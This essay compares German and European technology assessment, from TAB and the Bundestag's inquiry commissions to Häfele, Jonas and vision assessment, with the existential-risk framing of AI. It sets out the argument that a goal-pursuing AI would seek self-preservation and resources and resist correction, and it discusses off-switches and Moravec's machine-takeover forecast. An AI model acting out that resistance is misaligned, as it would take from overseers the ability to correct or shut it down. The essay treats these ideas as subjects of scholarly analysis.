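# How national traditions of technology assessment shaped the framing of AI risk in Germany and Europe

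## Technology assessment and existential risk: the two ideas compared

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's possible effects on society, done to inform political decisions. The US Congress gave the practice its name and its first institution, and European parliaments took it up from the 1980s on. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The idea developed mostly among philosophers and computer scientists in Britain and the United States. Both concern the future effects of technology, and people from both traditions have written at length about artificial intelligence (AI), but their concerns differ greatly. Assessors in Germany and its neighbours have mostly written about matters such as discrimination, privacy, jobs and the quality of public debate. In the British and American discussion, the possibility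 that AI could wipe out humanity became a subject for hearings and summits.

### What assessors do

Technology assessment starts from what Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, calls ambivalence. Modern societies cannot do without technical progress, but it keeps bringing consequences that nobody intended. Armin Grunwald is a philosopher who heads both the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe and the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which ITAS runs, so he describes the field as a practitioner. In his account, assessors look for unintended consequences early, bring in the values of the people affected and lay out several possible courses of action without calculating which is best. Grunwald borrows the image of a mapmaker, who draws the routes and leaves the choice to politicians.

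Grunwald, Krings and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Roots*, call risk the backbone of the field, and by risk they mean probable negative consequences. The American Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was the model for the European offices and ten to fifteen times their usual size. The law behind it called for early indications of "the probable beneficial and adverse impacts of the applications of technology". The words "probable" and "applications" matter for AI because assessors need some evidence that an impact is probable, and they start from a use, such as a chatbot in a clinic. Assessors have since loosened the first requirement, and Grunwald now writes of possible, plausible or probable developments, but they still start from uses.

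Roughly every eighteen months, the Bundestag's committees and parliamentary groups submit topics for TAB to assess. Recent rounds have drawn 40 to 50 topics, of which TAB can take on about twelve. A group of rapporteurs, one member from each party in parliament, chooses the topics by consensus, so the governing majority cannot vote down the opposition's topics. According to TAB's *About us* page, the office then obtains opinions from outside experts, holds workshops and often consults companies, public authorities and citizens before it writes its report. The responsible committee accepts the report, and the Bundestag usually publishes it as an official paper. Acceptance means that TAB has done what parliament commissioned, not that parliament agrees with the report.

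A typical TAB report covers the state of the technology, the social questions around it and the policy options. Early reports typically ran to several hundred pages, and TAB now also writes short papers. The reports usually set out alternatives and discuss the consequences of each instead of recommending one. TAB has written more than 200 of them, on subjects from nanotechnology to the yearly clock change.

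### Who sits at the table

An expert office like TAB is only one way to organise technology assessment. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which has twelve full members, also allows for permanent committees of members of parliament in its *Organisational rules*. France has such a committee, OPECST, in which deputies and senators lead the work themselves. Grunwald reads this as a model in which politics openly comes first. At the other extreme, the Dutch Rathenau Institute belongs to the Royal Academy of Sciences and has only loose ties to parliament.

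Germany also uses the inquiry commission (Enquete-Kommission), a temporary body in which members of parliament and outside experts vote together. Two such commissions in the 1980s helped lead to the creation of TAB. Commission members negotiate their findings, so the report records what parties and experts could agree on. An expert office such as TAB has more freedom to describe a disagreement and leave it open.

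In a consensus conference, the best-known kind of citizens' panel, a small group of lay people questions specialists and then writes down its own judgement. The Danish Board of Technology became the standard example of an institution that uses this method. *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014) treats such methods as additions to expert analysis, which remains the basis. It also reports earlier research showing that institutions further from parliament tend to involve more outsiders and use more methods.

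These arrangements affect which risks an assessment covers, since someone has to ask about a risk first. Grunwald counts it as an advantage that the Bundestag chooses TAB's topics, because the office then does not spend time on things parliament has no interest in. The drawback is that a danger no party asks about can go unassessed for a long time. TAB has some ways of its own to counter this, including a regular scan for early technological trends and, since 2023, a "Resilience Radar" for systemic threats to infrastructure such as energy and food supply.

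### The Collingridge dilemma

Technology assessors want to identify harms early, when the least is known about them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies it to AI, with the wording "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

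Collingridge used the car as an example. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission judged that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could then have written a sensible law about smog or suburbs. By the time those effects became clear, whole cities depended on driving and large industries had strong reasons to resist regulation. Regulators eventually cleaned up exhaust fumes, but only after millions of polluting cars were on the road.

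The dilemma is less crippling than it sounds, partly because a new technology can do harm in a familiar way. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes this point in its review of about forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks. A new engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand. Nuclear power and civil aviation lack that advantage, but their operators can build in layers of safety and are few enough to supervise. The review's hard cases are those where the mechanism of harm is new, where the damage depends on how people and politics respond, or where the technology is a broad and poorly defined capability. AI appears to fit all three descriptions.

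Collingridge did not think the problem hopeless either. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read his remedies. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer small units with low fixed costs, and to choose technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. This last quality is called corrigibility, a word AI safety researchers later used for a system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

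Technology assessment and the existential-risk literature both use the Collingridge dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers including existential threats, includes it. The two traditions differ on the remedy. Collingridge proposed making errors survivable and learning from them, but the central claim of the existential-risk literature is that some errors are not survivable.

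In 1994 Gotthard Bechmann, a German theorist of technology assessment, described another difficulty, which Grunwald and colleagues retell. If people heed an early warning, nobody can check whether the harm would have come, and if they ignore it and the harm comes, the warning was useless. With most technologies, survivors can at least learn from having ignored a warning.

### Existential risk and the argument about AI

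Accounts of the Anglophone existential-risk tradition usually start with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that people would need to invent only the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

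The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the general concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper, defining it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His list of such risks included nuclear war, engineered pathogens and badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field). He argued that trial and error cannot work for these risks, because after the first error there may be nobody left to learn from it. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed the argument about AI in full and reached a wide public.

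Several research institutions took up the idea of existential risk. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Cambridge has had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012. In California, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000 under another name, worked on the technical side of the problem long before AI companies took an interest.

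Stripped down, the argument about AI goes like this:

1. Developers will build highly capable systems that pursue goals, because a system that can plan and act towards an aim is more useful than one that only answers questions.
2. Capability does not settle what the goal is. A very intelligent system could have almost any aim, good, bad or pointless.
3. Most goals make the same few means useful. A system that someone switches off will not reach its goal, and with more money, computing power or influence it will usually reach it more surely. So self-preservation and the pursuit of resources tend to follow without anyone putting them in.
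4. Goals are hard to specify. Developers can write down or train only a stand-in for what people want, and the stand-in may come apart from the real thing when the system gets stronger or meets a new situation.
5. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction. If it were also much more capable than people, it could succeed, and the loss of control would be permanent.

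None of this requires an AI to be conscious or to hate anyone, but the steps can be disputed. The third step depends on the AI having long-term goals, since a system that works on a limited task for an afternoon has little use for extra power. Training might also produce goals that are imperfect but good enough. The last step assumes that people fail to notice the problem while they can still fix it. Defenders reply that companies have strong commercial reasons to give their systems longer tasks and more freedom. They add that people can correct a system only if it does not hide its faults or resist, and the third step implies that it would resist.

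When Bostrom published the book, nobody had a system on which to test much of this, and his case rested on reasoning about goals in general. Technology assessors are trained to distrust that kind of evidence. But if the outcome is the end of humanity, even a chance of a few per cent would be reason enough to act, and waiting for good evidence could mean waiting too long.

### Framing: one chatbot, two descriptions

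Framing means choosing what counts as the problem, whose problem it is and what kind of evidence bears on it. Everyone who writes about a technology does this, including technology assessors. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is an example of how much framing can matter.

Early in 2023 the Bundestag asked TAB to study ChatGPT. Albrecht (2024), in *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft* ("ChatGPT as a double challenge for scholarship"), summarizes the result, starting with the technology and its limits. ChatGPT writes fluently but invents facts and references, reproduces distortions in its training texts, is opaque about personal data, and takes a lot of energy to train. The summary then covers uses, under the heading "It depends on the application!" (translated). In health care, a chatbot might comfort someone who cannot get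 therapy, but it has no link to the people around that person in a crisis. In the media, automated texts could spread disinformation and erode trust, though better translation could also bring language communities closer together. Albrecht cites a trial at the Bavarian public broadcaster, where an earlier model's texts needed so much editing that using them saved no work.

A writer in Bostrom's tradition could describe the same chatbot without mentioning a clinic or a newsroom. Albrecht presents the stage of training in which OpenAI used human feedback to adjust the answers as the way the company suppressed racist, sexist or illegal content, and adds in a footnote that the work apparently went to badly paid people in low-wage countries. The other writer would treat this stage as a case of step four, because the system learned to produce what its raters approved of, which resembles what people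 want but is not the same. Albrecht also reports that the leap in ability surprised even experts. An assessor would see that as a reason to map the possible uses quickly. To someone worried about extinction, it suggests that the next leap may also come without warning, and that researchers should study the whole series of models, of which ChatGPT is an early member.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they involve different decision-makers, evidence and harms. In the first, the chatbot is a matter for hospitals, schools, editors and lawmakers, and the evidence is documented failures and field trials. The harms fall on identifiable people now, and those people can take part in the decision. In the second, it is a matter for a handful of companies and the governments able to restrain them. The evidence is the trend in capabilities and the argument about goals, and the harm would be irreversible.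 Nothing on Albrecht's list threatens the survival of humanity, and few items on it would be the top priority for someone persuaded by the five steps.

German technology assessors had thought about catastrophe for decades before they were asked about ChatGPT, so timidity about disasters does not explain why the two approaches list such different risks for the same technology. Grunwald and colleagues recall that existential risks were a common subject in the 1980s and 1990s, the years of the nuclear arms race, the hole in the ozone layer and Chernobyl. In 2011, a TAB study of a long, widespread power blackout in Germany found that many people would die after only a few days.

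## German technology assessment from nuclear power to expert systems, 1973 to 1998

Much of this German thinking about catastrophe began with nuclear power. In the 1970s the West German government planned dozens of reactors. Protesters occupied the building site at Wyhl, in the south-west, and tens of thousands of people marched against the plants at Brokdorf and Kalkar. The accident that opponents feared most had never happened anywhere, so neither side could cite a record of damage. A physicist who worked on reactors and a philosopher who distrusted large technologies each tried to work out how to reason about such a danger, years before the Bundestag had an office for these questions.

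### Häfele's hypothetical risks

Wolf Häfele directed the West German project at the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre to develop a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses. Engineers normally learn by trial and error. When a boiler bursts, they find out why and build the next one with thicker walls. In his 1974 essay *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, Häfele argued that they cannot learn about the worst reactor accident this way, because nobody would cause one on purpose and it should be extremely rare. If engineers calculate that a plant will melt down once in a million years, a hundred plants would have to run for ten thousand years before anyone could expect to see a meltdown.

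Engineers estimate the probability of a reactor accident by testing how often parts such as valves and pumps fail, then calculating how often enough of these faults would coincide to cause one. The tests can measure individual failure rates, but they cannot show that the list of possible failures is complete. Häfele called such risks hypothetical and concluded that arguments about them must remain inconclusive. He expected other large technologies to pose the same difficulty and did not mean it as an objection to nuclear power. He thought society would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

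Nick Bostrom's argument that trial and error cannot work for existential risks is close to Häfele's argument about nuclear power. Häfele was in a better position, though, because reactor parts such as valves could be tested individually.

In March 1979, the month of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Bundestag set up an inquiry commission on future nuclear energy policy. The Social Democrat Reinhard Ueberhorst chaired it, and Häfele joined as an expert alongside critics of nuclear power. In 1980 the commission described four paths for the country's energy supply, two that greatly expanded nuclear power and two that did without it. It asked what each would require of the economy, the environment, other countries and society, rather than trying to settle whether reactors were safe enough. Most members wanted to leave the basic choice open until about 1990. German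 assessors still work in much the same way, and the commission's test of "social compatibility" later appeared in papers on AI.

### Jonas and the stake that nobody may wager

Hans Jonas, a German-Jewish philosopher who had left Germany in 1933 and taught in New York, published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* in 1979 (in English, *The Imperative of Responsibility*). It became a bestseller in West Germany. His argument runs roughly as follows:

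1. Power outruns foresight. Older ethics dealt with actions whose effects stayed near the person acting. Modern technology has effects that reach across the globe and over centuries, and people's ability to predict them lags behind their ability to cause them.
2. Fear helps people to see what they value. They often recognise what matters to them only when they imagine losing it, so they have a duty to picture the distant harm and let it affect them. Jonas called this the heuristics of fear.
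3. A possibility is enough to start with. Nobody can prove a forecast about the far future, but a merely possible catastrophe already shows what is at stake.
4. The bad forecast takes precedence over the good one. Evolution proceeds in small steps and can survive its mistakes, while technology takes large steps and leaves little time to correct them. Technical developments also gather momentum, so people are freer at the first step than at any later one.
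5. People may gamble with some things. Every action puts other people's interests at some risk, and a statesman may even risk the nation's existence to save it from destruction. Nobody may take a risk of that size merely to make life better.
6. Humanity's existence may never be the stake. A person may perhaps choose to die, but humanity has no right to suicide, and future people cannot agree to the bet. Where an action could end humanity, decision-makers must treat the doubtful danger as if it were certain.

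This argument is very close in form to the later argument about existential risk. Both rest on an irreversible loss, the failure of trial and error, and the claim that a small chance of total loss outweighs large and likely gains.

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential disaster, which means comparing risks and putting effort where it lowers the total risk most. Jonas instead laid down a prohibition that protects the essence of humanity as well as its survival. He discussed life extension, behaviour control and genetic manipulation as examples of technology applied to human beings. Bostrom, who helped to found the World Transhumanist Association, had hopes for some of these, whereas for Jonas humanity might already be lost if it redesigned itself.

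Jonas's rule is hard to apply because both pursuing a technology and giving it up often carry a risk of serious harm. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that gives up a medical technology may leave people to die of a disease it could have treated. If the mere possibility of harm is enough to stop a project, people can stop any project by imagining a harm. Jonas's defenders can answer that he wanted serious long-range forecasting and allowed great risks to avert a great evil. This deals with far-fetched forecasts but doesn't help much when the forecasts on both sides are serious. The dispute over AI looks like such a case, since advocates of faster development also argue that lives would otherwise be lost.

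### Seventeen years of dispute over an office

While Häfele and Jonas were writing, the Bundestag was arguing about who should advise it on technology. Committees of the US Congress had wanted an early-warning system for the effects of technology since the late 1960s, and in 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Böhret and Franz (1985), in *Technologiefolgenabschätzung durch das Parlament*, describe how it worked. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and a nonvoting director. The director led eighty to ninety researchers, who also hired outside contractors. A council of ten experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies advised the office.

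In the spring of 1973 the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, proposed a similar office for the Bundestag. Critics objected that it would become a counter-bureaucracy and would sacrifice political aims to technical constraints. The Christian Democrats went on to propose a commission, a forecasting unit, a working group and, in 1981, a steering group, but each proposal failed. The research committee did agree on a compromise in 1978, which set aside a million marks for the following year, with 40 per cent to be shared equally among the parliamentary groups. The other committees involved could not agree, so nobody spent the money.

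All parties accepted that the government knew more about technology than parliament did, but the proposals still failed. Böhret and Franz attribute this to the parliamentary system. In the United States, Congress as a whole checks the president, so both parties gain from a strong office. In a parliamentary system, the governing parties support the government and the opposition scrutinizes it. An office that made parliament better informed would mostly have helped the opposition, and the majority did not want to fund one. This explanation fits what happened next. After the Christian Democrats took over the government in 1982, the Social Democrats, now in opposition, proposed a new body, and the Greens added a plan for an independent foundation. In Böhret and Franz's view, members of parliament worried more about the balance of power in the Bundestag than about the effects of technology.

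In March 1985 the Bundestag's parliamentary groups settled on an inquiry commission as a minimal, temporary solution. It had nine members of parliament and eight outside experts, among them an official of the trade union federation, a manager from the chemical company Bayer and Ueberhorst, who had chaired the nuclear commission. Its brief was to propose a permanent form of technology assessment and to study particular technologies, including the effects of "expert systems", the AI programs of the day. The Social Democrats had wanted the study to concentrate on employees, and the agreed brief covered jobs, living and working conditions, democratic structures and the environment. The Bundestag thus framed AI as a matter of work and social change before any assessor had written about it.

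The commission made its proposal in 1986, critics attacked it, and the next Bundestag set up a second commission. TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* describes the three rival models in the second commission's 1989 report. The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted to give political control to the existing research committee and pay an outside institute to do the studies largely independently. The Social Democrats wanted a new committee with about fifteen researchers inside parliament. The Greens still wanted a foundation, led jointly by politicians and outside experts. The coalition passed its own model on 16 November 1989.

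In the official reasons for the decision, the research committee argued that political debate should "reduce irrational attitudes and strengthen orientation and trust". It counted on good information to calm people down, though it also wanted to reduce the risks of new technologies. Jonas, by contrast, thought people were not frightened enough, and that fear, properly cultivated, would show them what they stood to lose. Most of the technologies that TAB went on to study gave nobody reason to fear for humanity's survival. But because its founders expected it to reduce irrational attitudes, TAB started at some distance from anyone who predicted a catastrophe.

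On 29 August 1990 the Bundestag signed a three-year contract with the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, where Häfele had run his breeder project, and TAB began work. The centre's department for applied systems analysis, which became ITAS in 1995, ran the office. TAB's first report, in 1991, was a preliminary study of Sänger, a planned space transport system. In March 1993 the Bundestag made the arrangement permanent, this time by agreement among the parliamentary groups, according to TAB's German account.

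The rapporteurs decide by consensus, which gives both sides what they had lacked since 1973. The opposition can raise a subject the government would rather avoid, and the majority does not have to fear that its opponents will use the office against it. The rapporteurs also review the finished report before the committee accepts it, and since acceptance does not mean agreement, no group has to fight over the conclusions. However, one reluctant group can hold up a topic. This does little harm to a subject like energy storage, which every party has some reason to study, but it makes it harder to commission a study of a danger that most members regard as science fiction.

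Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government. They cut OTA's funding, and the office closed at the end of September 1995. Its board was evenly split between the parties but could not protect it, because the majority in Congress controlled the budget. Europeans had already copied the OTA model by the time the office closed.

### Expert systems

AI was a small field in West Germany when the dispute over the office began. *Soziale Dynamik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Hirsch-Kreinsen 2022) dates its organised beginning to a meeting of about thirty scientists in Bonn in February 1975. In the 1980s companies and ministries took an interest, and researchers began to promise commercial uses. According to *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (Seising 2023), expert systems, which came from the United States,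 shaped the field in that decade.

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules and applies them to a case. A factory might ask its most experienced mechanic how to find a fault, and a programmer might write down the answers like this:

1. If the motor does not start and the control lamp is dark, the machine has no power.
2. If the machine has no power and the fuse is intact, suspect the supply cable.
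3. If the motor does not start and the control lamp is lit, suspect the starter.

A second program, the inference engine, works through the rules. It asks a trainee whether the motor starts and whether the lamp is lit. If both answers are no, rule 1 applies and yields the fact that the machine has no power. The program can then use rule 2, so it asks about the fuse, and if the fuse is intact it recommends checking the cable. If the trainee asks why, it can list the rules it used. Real systems had hundreds or thousands of rules, and many of them worked with degrees of certainty.

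If a mouse has gnawed through a wire inside the control panel, no rule covers the fault, and the program will name the wrong part or none at all. It cannot detect that a fault falls outside its rules. It also has no goals, and so no reason to avoid being switched off. The argument that AI could cause human extinction assumes capable systems that pursue goals, so it does not apply to this program, whether it has three rules about a motor or three thousand.

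The second inquiry commission published its findings in *Chancen und Risiken des Einsatzes von Expertensystemen in Produktion und Medizin* ("Opportunities and risks of using expert systems in production and medicine"; Deutscher Bundestag, 1990). The commission had chosen two areas of use, as technology assessors usually do, and ordered expert reports on both. Lutz and Moldaschl (1989) wrote one about factory workers, *Expertensysteme und industrielle Facharbeit* ("Expert systems and skilled industrial work"). They admitted that firm empirical evidence was still missing, so they examined how the systems might affect workers' qualifications. German assessors could reason about effects that nobody had yet observed, as long as the effects were of a familiar kind.

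### What the engineers feared

The fullest German discussion of AI from these years came from the Association of German Engineers (VDI), which set up a committee on AI in December 1988. In 1989 the research ministry encouraged the technical associations to start a public debate on expert systems, and paid for part of the committee's work. The twenty members included philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists as well as people from Daimler-Benz, Siemens Nixdorf and the drug company Schering. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Cremers, Seetzen and Wachsmuth 1994), the committee started by asking how philosophers of the time understood the human being, what picture of the human being AI researchers took for granted, and how a more developed AI would change that picture.

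The committee had published its main papers as a basis for discussion in 1992, and a second edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz* followed (Cremers, Haberbeck and colleagues, 1993). The committee's concern for the image of the human being had a practical side. Jürgen Seetzen, one of the editors, reported that prominent Americans in the field had called the brain a "meat machine" and had suggested that people might be glad if intelligent machines one day kept them as pets. He thought such talk had influenced how governments spent research money. The image of the human being also mattered for design, because engineers who believe that thinking is only rule-following will build machines to replace people where they might otherwise have built machines to help them.

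The worry about skills was more concrete. Knowledge is scarce and expensive, but if a company can copy an expert's knowledge onto a second machine at almost no cost, the price of average qualifications falls. The committee also asked where new experts would come from once machines did the work beginners used to learn on. The computer scientist Jörg Siekmann, whom Cremers and colleagues quote at length, predicted that millions of workers would see their qualifications lose value and then lose their jobs. He still opposed any attempt to stop the technology, because some of the work robots took over was as brutal as that of galley slaves.

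Other evidence suggested that fears about expert systems were at least premature. Companies already used such systems for technical diagnosis, but none had yet got rid of its experts, and users quickly learned the stored knowledge. Dostal (1993) found in *Expertensysteme und Beschäftigung* that AI still could not take over people's tasks comprehensively.

It was also unclear who would be liable if a system ordered a repair on its own and the repair went wrong. The committee expected human work to shift towards making decisions and taking responsibility for them, but a person who signs what a machine has prepared may be responsible only in name. Ethical discussion could then narrow to who pays when something goes wrong.

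Horst Röpke of Schering wrote the chapter on potential dangers and put "computer credulity" first. He argued that people are tempted to trust a printout and cannot fully check the result of a complex calculation. After a while they stop looking for alternatives and regard the computer as responsible. He disliked the phrase "dialogue between man and machine" because it teaches people to see a partner where there is only a program. He also feared that machine translation would flatten the German language, that mental arithmetic would decline, and that dishonest vendors would sell worthless systems that customers could not test. Several of these complaints could be made about chatbots today.

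Röpke warned that errors in AI systems could have devastating effects, but he listed no danger that would end in mass death. He explicitly left out deliberate misuse. He remarked that the international race for AI did not encourage the field to examine itself critically. He ended by repeating his view that AI systems are only tools, and that people must keep them within limits they can take responsibility for.

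Some of his colleagues came much closer to the question of control. Anton Kremeier, of a state materials-testing office, considered machines that build their own model of their surroundings and derive new situations from it. He wrote that nobody could be sure in advance that the results would be in people's interest. In a joint chapter, seven members pointed out that some programs can change their own structure, and judged the consequences to be as hard to estimate as the course of evolution.

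Paul Schreiber, who worked for the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety, wanted AI products to include special functions that monitor the rest of the system. His example was a large mobile robot that people must be able to switch off safely after it makes a wrong decision, by radio if necessary. He asked for standard solutions that could be tested once and used in many products, and for safety research alongside the development of AI. People who worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, ask for much the same.

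Schreiber was concerned with reliable engineering, since the radio link might fail or the operator might not grasp the situation in time. In the argument about extinction, the machine also has a reason to keep people from using the switch. No such machine existed in 1992, and it would have been odd for an occupational safety expert to design against one. But his solution depends on the machine being indifferent to whether people use the switch, an assumption he had no need to state.

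### American assessors and later commissions

OTA's published work suggests that it treated AI no more dramatically than the Germans did, despite the American talk about meat machines and pets. *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) examined how programmable machines would affect employment, training and the working environment. *Information Technology R&D* (1985) took AI as one of four case studies, alongside fibre optics, software engineering and advanced computer architecture, and focused mainly on whether American research could keep its lead over foreign competitors. OTA paid more attention to competition with Japan than the German papers did, but its concerns would otherwise have been familiar to an engineer on the VDI committee.

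OTA was also willing to study mass death. Its 1979 report *The Effects of Nuclear War* estimated the deaths from several kinds of attack. American assessors, like the Germans, studied catastrophe where they saw a mechanism that could cause it, and they saw none in the AI of the 1980s. So the contrast between German and American attitudes to AI risk did not begin with the two countries' assessment offices. The idea that AI might end humanity developed outside OTA, among mathematicians, roboticists and philosophers. When American politicians later took it up, OTA, which might have examined it for them, had been closed for two decades.

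German inquiry commissions repeatedly examined information technology. The Bundestag's *Deutschlands Weg in die Informationsgesellschaft* (1998), the final report of a commission on the future of the media, opens with a forecast by the management consultant Roland Berger that no stone will be left standing on another. Berger used this biblical phrase in writing about the economics of the information society.

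*Künstliche Intelligenz parlamentarisch (mit)gestalten* (2021) compares how German parliamentary commissions wrote about new information technologies, including AI, over forty years. It finds that recent reports contain fewer concrete recommendations to parliament than the early ones and put less weight on politicians' power to shape the technology. That is a little surprising, since the commission on AI of 2018 to 2020 was dealing with a more powerful technology than the early commissions were. One reason may be that the commissions of the 1980s expected the technology to arrive slowly and through German factories, where German law could regulate it. But the number of recommendations is a rough measure, since a short list may also mean that the members disagreed more.

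### Moravec's machines

The weakness of AI at the time explains much of why the German papers of this period contain no extinction scenario, but the VDI committee did consider much stronger machines. In the joint chapter, seven members sketched three stages of development. In the first, conceivable within ten years, machines would take over routine intellectual work. In the second, perhaps within thirty, machines would draw usable conclusions from vague knowledge, and the members thought breakthroughs in automatic translation and in tools for writing software possible. This was a good guess, since ChatGPT came out in 2022, thirty years after 1992. In a later third stage, machines might be spontaneous, creative and purposeful and might deliberately change the situations they encountered.

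The argument that AI could cause human extinction assumes a machine with purposes of its own. The seven authors doubted that such a machine would come but thought the possibility worth discussing. They asked mostly about work, including what people would do if machines produced nearly all goods, and where they would find meaning if meaning comes largely from creative work. They brought these questions with them and kept asking them even when they imagined a powerful technology, so their framing did not depend only on the technology being weak. The most drastic outcome they mentioned at this stage was taken from an American.

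Hans Moravec, a roboticist in Pittsburgh, expected a computer to match human intelligence in about fifty years, once it could do ten trillion operations a second. Machines would then do all the work and run the companies, and people would be consumers who no longer mattered to society's further development. He suggested that people could see the machines as their products and let them inherit human culture, and he did not present this future as a warning.

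In their introduction to this part of the volume, Ipke Wachsmuth and Michael Wilker asked whether anyone should want what Moravec forecast, setting aside whether it was technically possible. They noted that scientists hardly discussed its feasibility seriously. They took the vision seriously anyway, because the American missile defence programme SDI had shown that a vision of something barely imaginable can guide research programmes and attract investment. Even if such a project reaches only part of its goal, the effects can be almost impossible to undo, so Moravec's forecast could do harm without coming true.

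This was a sensible reply to Moravec, who had recommended the takeover. But it treats the takeover as a plan that people might choose, pay for and regret, and that could be stopped by persuading its backers. An unwanted takeover by machines whose makers had meant well would need a different answer, which would depend mainly on the feasibility question that Wachsmuth and Wilker had set aside. Jonas's rule would have been the natural guide, since it tells people how to act on a possible end of humanity before anyone has settled how likely it is. The volume's introduction lists Jonas among important philosophers, and Kremeier's chapter cites him for the thought that responsibility is the burden of freedom, but Kremeier does not mention the wager.

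## How assessors learned to treat distant futures, 1995 to 2013

German assessors met ideas like Moravec's again around the turn of the century, this time in their official work on nanotechnology, which deals with structures measured in billionths of a metre. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler had described an "assembler", a machine that would build any object atom by atom, perhaps even steak from grass and water. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in the magazine *Wired* that machines able to copy themselves could run out of control. His article helped start a fierce debate in the arts pages of German newspapers.

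Nobody could assess the assembler in the usual way, because it had no users and there was nothing to test. It still influenced public spending. The US government promoted its nanotechnology programme under the title "Shaping the World Atom by Atom", and Grunwald points out in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures* that this title refers directly to Drexler's ideas.

### Nanotechnology and human enhancement

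All the parliamentary groups on the Bundestag's research committee wanted a study of nanotechnology, and TAB completed it in 2003. TAB calls it the first comprehensive study of the subject in the world. In *Nanotechnology*, Paschen, Coenen and colleagues (2003) described nanotechnology as a key technology that would have decisive economic, ecological and social effects, and they called for more research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment. TAB also covered futurist ideas, devoting the main article of its June 2003 newsletter to the utopias and visions of nanotechnology.

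The assembler was never built. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that it could not work, and Grunwald, writing some thirty years after Drexler's book, sees no progress towards it. Regulators instead had to deal with the possible toxicity of nanoparticles. Anyone who had worked on these studies had good reason to distrust the next dramatic forecast, although a failed forecast in one field is weak evidence about forecasts in another.

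In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, of the US National Science Foundation, edited a report on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would "converge" and make human enhancement possible, meaning the use of technology to raise people's abilities instead of curing their illnesses. The European Commission responded with an expert group, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann of the Technical University of Darmstadt wrote its 2004 report. According to Decker (2023), in *Emerging and enabling technologies*, the Americans started from what the sciences could do and then considered the implications for society, while the Europeans started from social and environmental goals and looked for technologies to serve them, such as small devices for early diagnosis and sensors that warn people about pollution.

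The European Parliament took up human enhancement through STOA, its panel and research service for science and technology options. Christopher Coenen of ITAS, who had worked on TAB's nanotechnology study, wrote the 2009 STOA study with German, Dutch and Canadian colleagues. They compared the visions of enhancement with existing science. They rejected both a total ban and a complete lack of restrictions, and considered three policies workable: cautious support, cautious restriction, and case-by-case decisions. They also proposed a European body to develop common principles. The study thus brought the discussion of a distant future back to questions a parliament can decide, as assessment offices do when they can.

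### Vision assessment, step by step

A few years before these studies, John Grin, a Dutch political scientist, and Grunwald had edited a book on how to handle forecasts that nobody can test. They called their method vision assessment. Assessors examine the assumptions, interests and effects of a vision of the future without forecasting whether it will come true. In *The Lessons we Learnt*, Grin, Grunwald, Decker and colleagues (2000) write that at least one of them suspected many "revolutionary" visions of resting on the old assumptions that science supplies certain knowledge, that technology turns it into progress, and that society needs institutions that can translate one into the other.

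The procedure has never been as fixed as a laboratory protocol, but it comes down to roughly five steps, which the assembler can illustrate:

1. Collect the visions. Assessors gather the books, funding programmes and press articles in which a particular future appears. For the assembler they would start with Drexler's book, the American government's publicity and Joy's warning.
2. Uncover the assumptions. Grunwald sorts the ingredients of a vision by how well people can support them. They range from established knowledge, through estimates that rest on current knowledge, to suppositions and pure speculation, with value judgements mixed in. Chemists know a good deal about how atoms bind. That engineers can build whatever the laws of nature permit is only a supposition.
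3. Ask who gains. Assessors find out who wrote the vision, who pays the writers and what they want to achieve. Drexler had founded an institute that promoted his idea, and researchers could use the excitement to attract money. Warnings deserve the same questions, since fear also brings attention.
4. Judge the plausibility. Specialists compare the vision with the state of research, as Smalley did.
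5. Feed the result into the debate. Assessors tell politicians and the public what the vision takes for granted, and describe other possible futures next to it.

Grunwald's best example of why this is worth doing is the fast breeder, the type of reactor Häfele had worked on. West Germany built one at Kalkar for about seven billion marks because it promised an almost endless supply of energy. The reactor never produced any electricity, but the vision behind it still led to this spending, drew protests and helped the antinuclear movement grow.

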